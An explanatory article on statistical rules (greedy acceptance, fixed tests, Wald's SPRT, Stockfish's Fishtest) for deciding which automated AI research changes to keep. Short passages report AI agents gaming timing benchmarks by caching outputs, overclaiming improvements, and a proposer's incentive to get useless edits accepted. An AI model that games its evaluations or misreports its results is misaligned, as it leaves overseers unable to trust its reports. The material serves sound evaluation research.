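# Sequential Statistical Tests for Accepting Automated Model Changes That May Reduce Safety

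## How automated research loops decide which changes to keep

A sequential statistical test examines results as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence to decide. Clinical researchers, software companies and chess engine developers have long used such tests to compare a new version with the old one. AI developers now face the same decision on a larger scale, because automated research programs can propose hundreds of small changes in a few days, such as a different learning rate, a new filter on the training data or a reworded prompt. Developers need a rule for choosing which changes to keep. Most of these changes do very little, so the measured difference between old and new is often about as large as the difference between two runs of the same version. A change that raises a capability score may also make the system less safe.

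In each round of the loop, a *proposer*, usually a language model, suggests a change to the *incumbent*, the version now in use. The changed version is called the *candidate*. An evaluator runs the candidate and returns a score. The *gate* is the rule that determines, from the evaluation results, whether the candidate replaces the incumbent or is discarded. The proposer then bases its next suggestion on whichever version was kept.

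Each decision affects later ones because new changes are measured on top of those already kept. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on how to pay contributors to shared research of this kind, gives an example in which either of two changes alone improves the score by 1 unit and both together improve it by 5. If the gate keeps the first change, the second will later measure as a 4-unit gain, but if the gate discards the first, the second will measure as a 1-unit gain and may well be discarded too.

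### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a version of this loop small enough to describe completely. It is built around three files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and nobody edits it during a run. The second is the training script, which contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-text instructions written by the human.

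Every training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed, so a bigger model gets no extra training time. The score is validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it reverts to the previous script. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

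*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which reuses the task, states that the agent must not change the time limit, the data or the scoring function, and that a run that crashes or exceeds its time normally counts as a failure. These prohibitions are requests to the agent and, as AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* points out, do not prove that any access control enforces them.

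Automated research loops keep only a minority of the changes they test. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces the counts from two of Karpathy's charts, which show 15 improvements kept out of 83 experiments in one run and 29 out of 276 in another on a larger model. VentureBeat reported that the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments. The best-known run lasted two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that it found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, and that together they made training a larger model 11% faster. The speedup is better evidence than the overnight score because the agent had not selected changes on that larger model. But it measures only the combined effect of the 20 changes, so some of them may have contributed nothing.

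Karpathy's keep-or-discard rule is the *greedy rule*, which accepts any candidate whose measured score beats the incumbent's. It needs only one run per decision, but it also keeps candidates that scored higher by luck. Luck matters more as a search goes on because the real gains shrink. In the logs of one automated optimisation project, *Rehearse* (2026) found that 70% of the agent's modifications improved the metric in the first two iterations, compared with 43% from the sixth onward. Among the modifications that helped, the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

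It is harder to establish how much of AI development already runs this way. Karpathy expects wide adoption ("All LLM frontier labs will do this", in the post that Kahn quotes). In April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, still classed the best-known cases as anecdotes. These included autoresearch and two systems that had sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 account by the AI company Recursive, some candidates in the company's own kernel work only appeared fast because they stored old outputs or exploited the timing method, and people still inspected results before the company counted them as progress. By October, research agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) had eight GPUs each and decided how to divide the time between training and validation, and when to stop. These sources don't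 give an overall share, but they show agents running whole cycles of proposal, training and evaluation, with people checking at least some of the results.

### Checkpoints, procedures and harnesses

A gate can accept three kinds of object, and it is easy to collect evidence about one kind but adopt another. A *checkpoint* is a trained model with frozen weights. A *training procedure* is the code, data and settings that produce checkpoints. A *harness* is the prompts, tools, memory and surrounding code that make a language model an agent.

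Autoresearch shows how a loop can mistake chance for improvement. In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure started, one reader noticed that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's chart was titled "random seed 42 -> 137". A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In model training it typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, and no seed is better than another in general. The agent had tried a seed that happened to score better, and the greedy rule kept it.

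Whether keeping seed 137 was a mistake depends on what the loop was meant to produce. If Karpathy had wanted the five-minute model itself, its lower loss would have been a good reason to keep the seed, and he could have confirmed it on an independent set of text. But the loop keeps the training script. The next edit changes how training unfolds, and there is no reason to expect seed 137 to keep giving a lower loss under the new code or on a larger model.

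*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testing a checkpoint from testing a training procedure by what counts as one observation. For a checkpoint, an observation is the pair of scores that the candidate and incumbent get on one freshly drawn test example. For a training procedure, it is the pair of scores from one fresh training run of each. If a single trained model answers 10,000 test questions, that gives 10,000 observations about the checkpoint but only one about the training procedure. The inference also fails in the other direction, because a training procedure that is better on average can still produce a bad model in a given run.

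*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a paper on a self-improving detector of faked medical images, reports one configuration that scored 87.0, the best result in the study. Two repetitions with fresh streams of training cases scored 76.5 and 74.5, which brought the three-run average to 79.3, statistically indistinguishable from a control that did no learning. The 87.0 was a real score for one trained system, but it provided almost no evidence for the method.

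Harness edits don't change the model's weights, so testing them requires no training, only running the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with the same model. The result may not hold for other models or tasks. For example, a prompt that corrects a recurring error in one model may not help its successor. Small details of the prompt can also affect scores. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the text a model processes, used Llama models whose standard chat template inserts the evaluation date into the prompt. Re-running a maths benchmark on a later date moved their scores by 1.3 to 1.7 points.

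### Where the noise comes from

Even after settling what a score should measure, the score is only an estimate, and several kinds of chance affect it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two of them. *Data noise* comes from using a benchmark that is a finite sample of possible questions. *Prediction noise* occurs because a language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

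Some prediction noise remains even when a model always picks the most probable next word. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model answer 200 maths problems twice this way. The model was unchanged between passes, but nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. In a direct comparison, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 with 64 concurrent requests to 4 with one request at a time.

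When the change being judged is a training procedure, differences between training seeds add another source of error. The two final training runs in *zip2zip++* used the same recipe with different seeds and scored 67.8% and 66.0% on 1,319 maths problems. A greedy gate would have counted the difference as a gain of 1.8 points. The usual error bar covers only sampling error, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the spread between seeds was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark.

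Some automated systems now routinely check improvements against noise before accepting them. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) runs a fixed baseline over several seeds before it counts any improvement, then re-runs its best result on new seeds and accepts it only if the gain exceeds the measured noise by a set margin.

### Testing one candidate

A statistical gate starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the evidence has to overturn. Here, that claim is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. A *false acceptance* occurs when the gate accepts a candidate that is no better. The *level* of a test, written alpha, is the highest probability of false acceptance that the test allows, and is often set at 5%. Its *power* is the probability that it accepts a candidate that truly is better by some stated amount. Both numbers are necessary because a gate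 that rejects every candidate makes no false acceptances but also never accepts an improvement.

The easiest way to gain statistical power is a *paired comparison*, which runs both versions on the same tasks and analyses the differences task by task. Much of the data noise cancels because both versions face the same hard tasks. When each task is scored simply as right or wrong, only the *discordant pairs*, the tasks that exactly one version gets right, provide evidence about which version is better.

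Wu and colleagues use an exact test for this case. Let W be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves and L the number that only the incumbent solves. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these discordant tasks with probability at most one half. The test computes the probability of at least W heads in W + L tosses of a fair coin, and accepts the candidate if that probability is no higher than alpha. In the two runs from *zip2zip++*, 240 problems were discordant and split 132 to 108. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 14% of the time, so chance could easily produce the greedy gate's 1.8-point difference.

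How many tasks does it take to see a small gain that is real? Suppose the candidate is truly better by 1 percentage point and 10% of tasks are discordant. Then the candidate alone solves 5.5% of tasks and the incumbent alone solves 4.5%. For a level of 5% and a power of 80%, the standard approximation gives

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 6,200 paired tasks.

The two numbers in the bracket are the points of the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. A hand calculation confirms the result. Among 6,200 tasks, about 620 are discordant, and with no real difference the lead W − L would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √620, or 25. To hold false acceptances to 5%, the required lead must be about 41. A true gain of 1 point produces an average lead of 62, which is far enough above 41 that the candidate passes four times out of five.

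The number of tasks needed grows with the discordance rate and with the inverse square of the gain. At 18% discordance, the rate between the two *zip2zip++* runs, detecting the same 1-point gain would take over 11,000 tasks. Detecting a half-point gain at 10% discordance would take almost 25,000. If the two versions were tested on separate sets of tasks, with accuracy near 50%, detecting the 1-point gain would take about 31,000 tasks per version.

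Research agents often decide whether to keep a change based on little evidence. In a log from *VibeTraining-Bench*, an agent doubled one slice of its training data, saw the new version solve 8 of 30 validation tasks, and went back to the previous version. If only one of the two versions solves a task 10% of the time, 30 tasks yield about three of these discordant pairs. Even if all three favoured the new version, that would happen by chance one time in eight if the versions were equally good, so a test at the 5% level could not accept the change.

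Small samples can also raise false alarms about safety. Xu and colleagues describe a probe with too few test cases, in which self-training appeared to reduce a model's refusals by 10 points when no such drop had occurred. They recommend calculating how many test cases such a probe needs before running it, which in their study cost two dollars.

For training procedures, each observation is a pair of fresh runs, so the required sample is harder to collect. If a gain is half as large as the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs, the same formula gives about 25 pairs. If it is a tenth as large, detecting it requires about 620 pairs. At five minutes per run, judging a single edit would then take more than four days of continuous running. It therefore helps to decide in advance which gains are worth detecting.

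A gate built on this kind of test leaves three questions open. The first is when the evaluator can stop early without losing the 5% guarantee, since the sample size of 6,200 is chosen before any results come in and a hopeless candidate may be recognisable after 300 tasks. The second is how a developer should limit errors over a whole series of changes, since the guarantee covers only one decision. If 680 of the 700 changes in Karpathy's two-day run had been worthless, a gate at the 5% level would have accepted about 34 of them. The third is what safety evidence the gate should require before it accepts a change, and whether the same stopping rule can apply to that evidence. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and a candidate could improve on it while becoming more likely to help with something dangerous.

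## Why keeping every change that scores higher goes wrong, and when it does not

How well the greedy rule works depends on the mix of good, useless and harmful proposals.

Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 changes. Fifty truly raise the score by 0.5 points, 100 lower it by 0.5 points, and 850 have no effect on it. The evaluator compares each candidate with the incumbent once, on 1,000 paired tasks. If 10% of the tasks are discordant, the measured difference has a standard error of 1 point. Assume for simplicity that the effects of kept changes add up.

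A candidate with true effect d passes the greedy rule if its measured difference is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(d), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below x. A test at the 5% level requires a measured difference above 1.645 points, which happens with probability Φ(d − 1.645).

| True effect | Proposals | Chance of passing, greedy rule | Kept, greedy rule | Chance of passing, 5% test | Kept, 5% test |
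|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 50 | 69.1% | 34.6 | 12.6% | 6.3 |
| 0 | 850 | 50% | 425 | 5% | 42.5 |
| −0.5 | 100 | 30.9% | 30.9 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| All | 1,000 | | about 490 | | about 50 |

The net true gains are:

Greedy rule: 0.5 × (34.6 − 30.9) ≈ 1.9 points

5% test: 0.5 × (6.3 − 1.6) ≈ 2.4 points

The greedy rule keeps more than five times as many real improvements as the test. But harmful proposals are twice as common as helpful ones, and the 31 harmful ones it accepts cancel most of the benefit. The greedy rule would also leave the system truly worse than it was at the start in nearly one run in four, compared with about one in fifty for the test.

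The 5% test also does poorly, since about 44 of the 50 changes it keeps are no better than what they replaced. Its level limits how often a worthless change passes, but the share of passing changes that are worthless also depends on how rare real improvements are and on the test's power, which is only 13% here. The same problem affects A/B tests, in which a company shows the old version of a product to some users and a new version to others. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical success rate of such tests at 10%. At that rate, 22% of statistically significant improvements are false even when the power is 80%.

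### Why the gains of kept changes look too large

The greedy rule keeps 490 changes whose measured gains would add up to about 394 points, but their true gain is 1.9. For the 5% test, the measured total is about 104 points, against a true gain of 2.4.

Selection exaggerates the measured gains of kept changes, because each measurement is the true effect plus noise, and a candidate is more likely to pass when its noise is positive. Changes with no true effect that pass the greedy rule show an average gain of 0.8 points, all of it noise. A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration per kept change, because a weak candidate needs more positive noise to pass. Real half-point improvements show an average measured gain of 1.0 points when they pass the greedy rule and 2.1 points when they pass the 5% test.

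Kohavi and colleagues tested a published claim that rounding the corners of website buttons raised clicks by 55%. The original experiment had 919 visits and a p-value of 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 3.7% of the time. They ran three replications, each with about two million users or more, and clicks rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. None of these increases was statistically significant. If the true effect had been 2%, the original experiment's power, or chance of detecting the effect, would have been 3%, and a significant result would have exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 28.

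A developer can correct for selection by shrinking each estimate towards the average effect of all proposals. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, give a practical guide to such methods, which use the results of many experiments to improve the estimate for each one. Let μ be the average true effect, τ the standard deviation of true effects across proposals, and s the standard error of one measurement. If true effects follow a normal curve, the best estimate is

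(τ² × measured gain + s² × μ) / (τ² + s²).

In the example μ is −0.025 and τ² is about 0.037, so a measured gain of 2 points shrinks to about 0.05. The alternative is to measure the kept change again on fresh tasks, so that the luck that got it accepted does not affect the result.

Inflated scores also affect later decisions. If the gate stores the winning score and compares the next candidate with it, that candidate has to beat a score that was partly luck. The rule then gets stricter as the run goes on, by an amount that nobody chose. Re-evaluating the incumbent alongside each candidate avoids this.

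### The case for a lenient rule

The greedy rule did badly in the example because harmful proposals outnumbered helpful ones. If 75 proposals help, 75 harm and 850 do nothing, the greedy rule gains 14.4 points and the 5% test gains only 4.1.

This holds for any set of effects that is symmetric around zero. A positive measurement makes a true gain more likely than a true loss of the same size, even if only slightly. Accepting the candidate therefore has a positive expected effect, while rejecting it has none. If wrongly accepting a change is no worse than missing a gain, and useless changes do no harm, accepting every positive estimate maximises the expected gain. A 5% threshold would then reject some changes with a positive expected effect, favouring the current model without good reason.

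Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, work out how strict a company should be when its aim is to improve a metric over many experiments. They start from the effects seen in past experiments, which at Netflix cluster around zero. If true effects follow a normal curve and there are no costs, the company should accept a change when its measured gain, counted in standard errors, exceeds

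−μs / τ².

This is the greedy rule when μ is zero. The threshold rises when the average proposal is harmful, and it rises further if evaluations are noisy or the proposals' true effects differ little.

With the values from the original example, the formula gives a threshold of 0.68 standard errors, equivalent to a one-sided p-value of about 0.25. An exact calculation for the three groups gives 0.69. At that threshold the gate keeps about 240 changes and gains 4.8 points, at least twice the gain from either the greedy rule or the 5% test. The 5% test would be the best choice only if the standard error rose to about 2.4 points.

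For the Netflix programme that Sudijono and colleagues examine most closely, the best p-value threshold was nearer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, using a conventional cut-off of 1.96 standard errors could lose nearly 80% of the available returns. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), which uses data from eBay, gives a threshold of 0.45 for a single test. But eBay often tested one feature several times, and a team that can keep retrying needs a stricter threshold on each attempt. By the paper's calculation, 0.05 would be strict enough to account for the repeated tests in 99% of features. An agent that resubmits small variations of a failed edit similarly needs a stricter threshold.

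Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that whether to test many ideas roughly or a few ideas well depends on where the gains come from. A few large experiments are best if typical ideas supply most of the gain, but many small ones are better if most of it comes from rare, very large successes, because even a small experiment can detect a huge effect. A distribution of effects with such rare, very large successes is said to have "fat tails". Azevedo and colleagues found extremely fat tails in data from Microsoft's Bing search engine.

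Fat tails justify small samples, but they are a weaker reason to use a lenient threshold, because a change that truly gains 5 points, measured with a standard error of 1, almost always passes the 5% test too.

Many small tests can also be better when no idea is exceptional. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) derive an exact formula for the value of an experiment when effects follow a normal distribution. Using it, Sudijono and colleagues find that Netflix should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it does, if tests and ideas cost nothing. Many small tests are also better in the worked example. If the evaluator used all its tasks on 40 of the 1,000 proposals, the standard error would fall to 0.2 points and the gate would make few mistakes. But those 40 would include only two real improvements on average, and the best possible threshold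 would gain about 1 point instead of 4.8.

So a lenient rule works well when good proposals are about as common as bad ones, measurements are fairly precise and mistakes do little harm. If most remaining proposals do harm, or the noise is much larger than the real differences, a strict rule is better. An automated search may begin in the first situation and end in the second. In the optimisation project described earlier, later modifications helped less often than the first ones.

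It is hard to know when that point has come. Netflix can estimate μ and τ from past experiments with millions of users each, but the log of the 1,000-proposal loop would not be enough to estimate them well. The average measured effect would have a standard error of 0.03 points, larger in size than the true average of −0.025. The estimate of τ², whose true value is 0.037, would have an error of about 0.046. The developer couldn't tell this collection of proposals from one in which no change had any effect, and would have to guess whether the best threshold was 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05.

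The proposer may also respond to the threshold. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies firms that delegate experiments to a better-informed agent whose pay depends on noisy launch decisions. An AI proposer that earns reward for each accepted change has a similar incentive. The greedy rule accepts half of its useless edits on average, so the proposer can earn reward without finding any improvements.

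### When a wrong acceptance costs more than a missed gain

The case for leniency depends on changes that do nothing being harmless to keep. Suppose instead that one in 200 kept changes contains a safety regression that the score does not measure. The greedy rule keeps 490 changes and admits about 2.5 regressions on average, while the 5% test admits about 0.25. The chance of admitting at least one is 91% under the greedy rule and 22% under the test. About 2.1 of the greedy rule's 2.5 regressions come with changes that had no effect on the score, so most of its safety risk brings no improvement in score.

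The threshold that gained the most points also looks worse now, because the 240 changes it kept include 1.2 regressions on average, with a 70% chance of at least one. If each regression does as much harm as losing about 2.5 points of score, the 5% test becomes the better rule. If the harm is equal to more than about 9 points, even the 5% test does more harm than good, and the developer would do better to accept no changes until it has some evidence about safety.

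Sudijono and colleagues' framework can include this risk as a fixed penalty on every acceptance. If a regression does K points of harm and one in 200 accepted changes contains one, the penalty is K/200, and the gate should accept a change only if its expected gain is larger. Sudijono and colleagues calculate that to justify a 5% threshold at Netflix, the penalty would have to be about nine times the size of the average effect, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. In a separate calculation without the penalty, the 5% threshold is best if losses count about 60 times as much as gains. That weight is extreme for a button on a website, but it could well be too low for a change that might make a model more willing to help with an attack.

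The figure of one in 200 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that useless changes are as likely to hide a regression as real improvements are, which may be wrong. If an edit raises the score by making the model less cautious, the same change causes both the gain and the harm, and a stricter capability test will still accept it because the gain is real. Accepting fewer changes reduces the number of chances for harm, but the developer still does not know which of the accepted changes are harmful.

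### Rollback, complexity and lost search paths

Being able to undo changes makes it safer to accept them leniently. A company can switch off a bad website feature, and a research loop can restore an earlier version of its code. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the loop's own results will not show a regression that the score does not measure. By the time someone notices, the proposer may have built many later changes on top of the faulty one, and these may not work without it.

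Finding the faulty change is also harder when there are more candidates. A developer who removes each of 490 kept changes in turn needs 490 further comparisons. If each comparison had the original standard error of 1 point, this second round would be no better than the first at separating useless changes from half-point improvements.

Useless changes also make a system harder to understand, a problem that Sudijono and colleagues call accumulated complexity. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, provides evidence of this. METR reports that an AI research system working on the contest's code found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled program, a bug that people had missed for months.

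Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest in which only the optimiser and related settings may change, and the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But the agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had them remove components one at a time, a thorough round of pruning saved about 20 steps, because some accepted components had been doing harm. Pruning made up only about 5% of all runs.

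Wrongly accepting or rejecting a change can also lead the search to worse changes later. After a false acceptance, the proposer may conclude that the change worked and suggest more like it. Agents already misjudge their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the logged results of 119 research runs and found that only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real.

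A false rejection can be just as harmful if later ideas needed the discarded change, as with the two edits in the previous section that gained far more together than apart. The 5% test in the example rejects 44 of the 50 real improvements. Prime Intellect saw agents drop promising ideas early for another reason. The agents sometimes tried a new optimiser without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, then abandoned it when it did poorly. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished its planned decline. Repeating those runs would not have helped, because the comparison was biased against the new idea.

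A wrongly accepted change does less harm in an experimental branch than in a system in use. A developer can therefore let a search accept changes leniently in a sandbox, where a mistake wastes some computing time, and demand strong evidence before any of them reach the working system. Comparing the whole bundle of changes with the original version shows whether they help in total, and it takes much less testing than evaluating each change properly. But the bundle still contains every useless edit the search accepted, so pruning it first reduces the risk that one of them brings a hidden regression.

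### What the NanoGPT speedrun requires

The speedrun applies strict statistics to a search that both people and AI agents take part in. Entrants race to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. METR reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43.

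Some improvements were large, such as a 30% gain from adopting a new software library for the model's attention mechanism. But many recent records are only a fraction of a second faster than the one before. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a typical case, in which three students added a small adjustable gate to the model's attention layers, then used the improvement in quality to shorten training by 30 steps. This cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

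Trading quality for time in this way keeps entries close to the 3.28 limit, where luck can decide whether a run qualifies. Suppose a training script's average loss is one run-to-run standard deviation above the limit. A single run will finish below it 16% of the time, and an entrant who tries ten seeds has an 82% chance of at least one qualifying run. Without a further rule, entrants could set records by cutting training too short and submitting the lucky run, which Prime Intellect calls "seed hacking".

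The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code repository, therefore apply the limit to the average loss. Entrants must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average is no higher than 3.28. With ten runs and a standard one-sided t-test, the measured average has to be about 0.9 run-to-run standard deviations below the limit. Proving a record takes more runs under this rule, but later entrants can build on it with some confidence. A comment in the source text of *Modded-NanoGPT* describes the contest's purpose as finding out "which techniques actually work".

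Entrants try to improve speed, while the test applies to loss, which must not get worse. The limit on loss is also fixed. If each record only had to match the previous record's loss to within the noise, small increases could accumulate across records without any single entry failing.

The organisers did not require the statistical test for entries that only made the software run faster, since in theory such changes could not affect the loss. Records 22 to 25 were all exempt for this reason. The holder of record 24 later ran the test and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25 too, had an average loss of 3.281, which was over the limit. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, thought the cause was most likely his own change to some constants in the model's final layer. He had made it while re-timing record 21 with newer software, expecting a slight improvement. He let the four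 records stand because restoring the old constants would probably fix them, and record 26 brought the loss back under the limit.

Anyone could repeat the test because the contest had a published limit and a loss that was easy to measure. A safety regression introduced by a similarly exempt update might have no published limit and no easy measure. The rule also sets no fixed number of runs, so an entrant can keep adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.01. With an ordinary t-test, checking after every run raises the chance of a false record above 1%.

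## The sequential probability ratio test and its use in Stockfish

The speedrun's rules allow repeated checking, which weakens any ordinary test because the test's error rate holds only for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance.

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent are equally good. After n discordant pairs, the candidate's lead in wins over losses varies around zero with a standard deviation of √n, and the 5% test accepts the candidate if the lead exceeds 1.645√n. One check at the end gives a 5% chance of false acceptance. Adding a check at the halfway point raises this to about 8%, and ten equally spaced checks raise it to about 17%. With no limit on the number of checks, the evaluator is certain to accept the candidate eventually, because the lead in a series of fair coin tosses sooner or later exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

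### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, at Columbia University during the Second World War for industrial quality control. It compares two precise hypotheses and allows a check after every observation. For a model change, H0 could be that the candidate wins 50% of discordant pairs, and H1 that it wins 55%. If 10% of tasks are discordant, a 55% win rate is a gain of 1 percentage point, as in the first section's example.

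After each pair, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under H1 by their probability under H0. A win for the candidate multiplies this *likelihood ratio* by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so after W wins and L losses the log-likelihood ratio is

LLR = 0.0953 W − 0.1054 L.

The evaluator accepts the candidate when the LLR reaches an upper boundary, rejects it when the LLR reaches a lower one, and otherwise runs more tasks. Wald set the boundaries at

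upper = ln((1 − β) / α), lower = ln(β / (1 − α)),

where α is the allowed chance of false acceptance and β is the allowed chance of rejecting a candidate for which H1 is true. With both at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or plus and minus 2.94.

However often the evaluator checks the results, the chance of false acceptance cannot exceed a fixed limit. Any series of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. Summing over all such series shows that the total probability of acceptance is also at least 19 times as high under H1 as under H0. Since no probability exceeds 1, the chance of false acceptance is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. If the test's power is 95%, the chance is at most 5%.

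If the candidate truly wins 55% of discordant pairs, each pair adds on average 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050 to the LLR. The test ends near +2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the rest, so the final LLR averages about 2.65. The test therefore needs about 2.65 / 0.0050 ≈ 530 pairs on average. It takes about as long to reject a candidate that is no better. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 1,080 pairs.

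The fixed test in the first section had a power of 80% and needed 6,200 tasks. At the same power, an SPRT has boundaries of +2.77 and −1.56 and needs on average about 3,800 tasks for a candidate that is 1 point better and 2,700 for one that is no better. A candidate that is 1 point worse fails after about 1,000 tasks.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test, sequential or fixed, with error rates as low has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis. The proof assumes independent observations and exact probabilities under both hypotheses. It does not cover candidates whose true win rate is neither 50% nor 55%.

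### When the true effect lies between the hypotheses

Most real candidates won't match either hypothesis exactly. If the true effect lies a fraction r of the way from H0 to H1, the chance of acceptance with boundaries at ±2.94 is approximately

1 / (1 + 19^(1 − 2r)).

| True win rate on discordant pairs | Chance of acceptance | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.1% | 195 |
| 50% | 5% | 530 |
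| 51% | 15% | 690 |
| 52.5% | 50% | 860 |
| 55% | 95% | 530 |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 195 |

At 52.5% the LLR has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a boundary only by chance. These tests average 860 pairs, which is still fewer than the fixed test's 1,080, but about 27% of them run longer than 1,080 pairs and about 2% run longer than 3,000.

The developer can't avoid this by moving the hypotheses closer together. Michel Van den Bergh, who helped develop Stockfish's testing system, explains in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* that the expected length of a test grows with the inverse square of the gap between the hypotheses. Testing 50% against 52.5% would take about 2,100 pairs on average even if one of the hypotheses were exactly true. When choosing H1, the developer therefore has to decide which gains are too small to be worth detecting.

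### How Fishtest compares two chess engines

The longest public record of this test in use comes from Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers have improved through thousands of small patches. Gary Linscott wrote its testing system, a web application called Fishtest, which the project announced in May 2013 according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The month before, the project accepted a patch without a sequential test. The patch, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20130403-1714* as Joona Kiiski's "very unorthodox idea", had an estimated gain of 3.14 Elo with a margin of error of 3.4.

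Elo is the chess rating scale. Between nearly equal players, each additional Elo point raises a player's expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, with a draw counting as half a win.

A developer submits a patch, and volunteers' computers test it. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* describes, each computer downloads and compiles both versions of the engine, plays them against each other and uploads the results. The server updates the statistics and stops the test when it reaches a boundary.

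The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. Many of the openings are chosen to favour one side, which reduces draws, and the swap cancels the advantage. Fishtest then treats the pair of games as one observation with five possible scores, from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* reports that this five-outcome, or *pentanomial*, model requires substantially less testing than counting individual wins, draws and losses.

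We can calculate how much pairing games saves from an example test in Stockfish's contributor guide. The patch won 10,234 games, lost 10,021 and drew 17,753. Treating these 38,008 games as independent gives a variance of 0.133 per game, but using the scores of the pairs gives only 0.061, so ignoring the pairing would have more than doubled the number of games needed.

Wald's original test requires the exact probability of every outcome, but a hypothesis about Elo doesn't determine how often each of the five pair scores occurs. Fishtest uses a *generalised* SPRT, which fits the unknown probabilities to the data under each hypothesis and computes the likelihood ratio from the fitted values. Its error rates approach those of Wald's test as the allowed error rates get smaller, so at 5% they are approximate, but the developers have checked them by simulation.

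Fishtest states its hypotheses in *normalised Elo*, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of a game's result:

normalised Elo = 347.4 × (average score − 0.5) / standard deviation per game.

With normalised Elo, the expected length of a test depends only on the chosen hypotheses, not on the draw rate or the openings. In current tests, one normalised Elo point is smaller than one ordinary point. In a 30,000-game match from April 2025, reproduced in the Open Chess forum's thread *Stockfish*, an estimated gain of 1.26 ordinary Elo equalled 2.44 normalised Elo.

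For small effects, the LLR after n games is close to

n × (e₁ − e₀) × (e − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347.4²,

where e is the measured normalised Elo and e₀ and e₁ are its values under the two hypotheses. The example patch measured 3.93, against hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25. The formula gives 2.95, the same as the LLR that Fishtest reported.

### Bounds for gains and for simplifications

Fishtest calls the two hypothesised values the test's *bounds*. It first tests a patch meant to make the engine stronger in short games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. The bounds are 0 and 2, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, and a commit from May 2026 that Next Chess Move reproduces still uses them. If the patch passes, Fishtest tests it in games six times as long, with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5. The short test removes most bad patches with little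 computation, and the long one checks that the gain persists when the engine has more time to think.

A patch that simplifies the code also has to pass at both speeds, but with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. Simpler code is worth having even if the engine gets no stronger, so the test only has to rule out a meaningful loss. The formula for the chance of acceptance shows how much that chance differs between the two procedures for the same patch, assuming its true effect is equal at both speeds.

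| True effect (normalised Elo) | Passes both gain tests | Passes both simplification tests |
|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | under 0.01% | 0.25% |
| −0.5 | under 0.01% | 46% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
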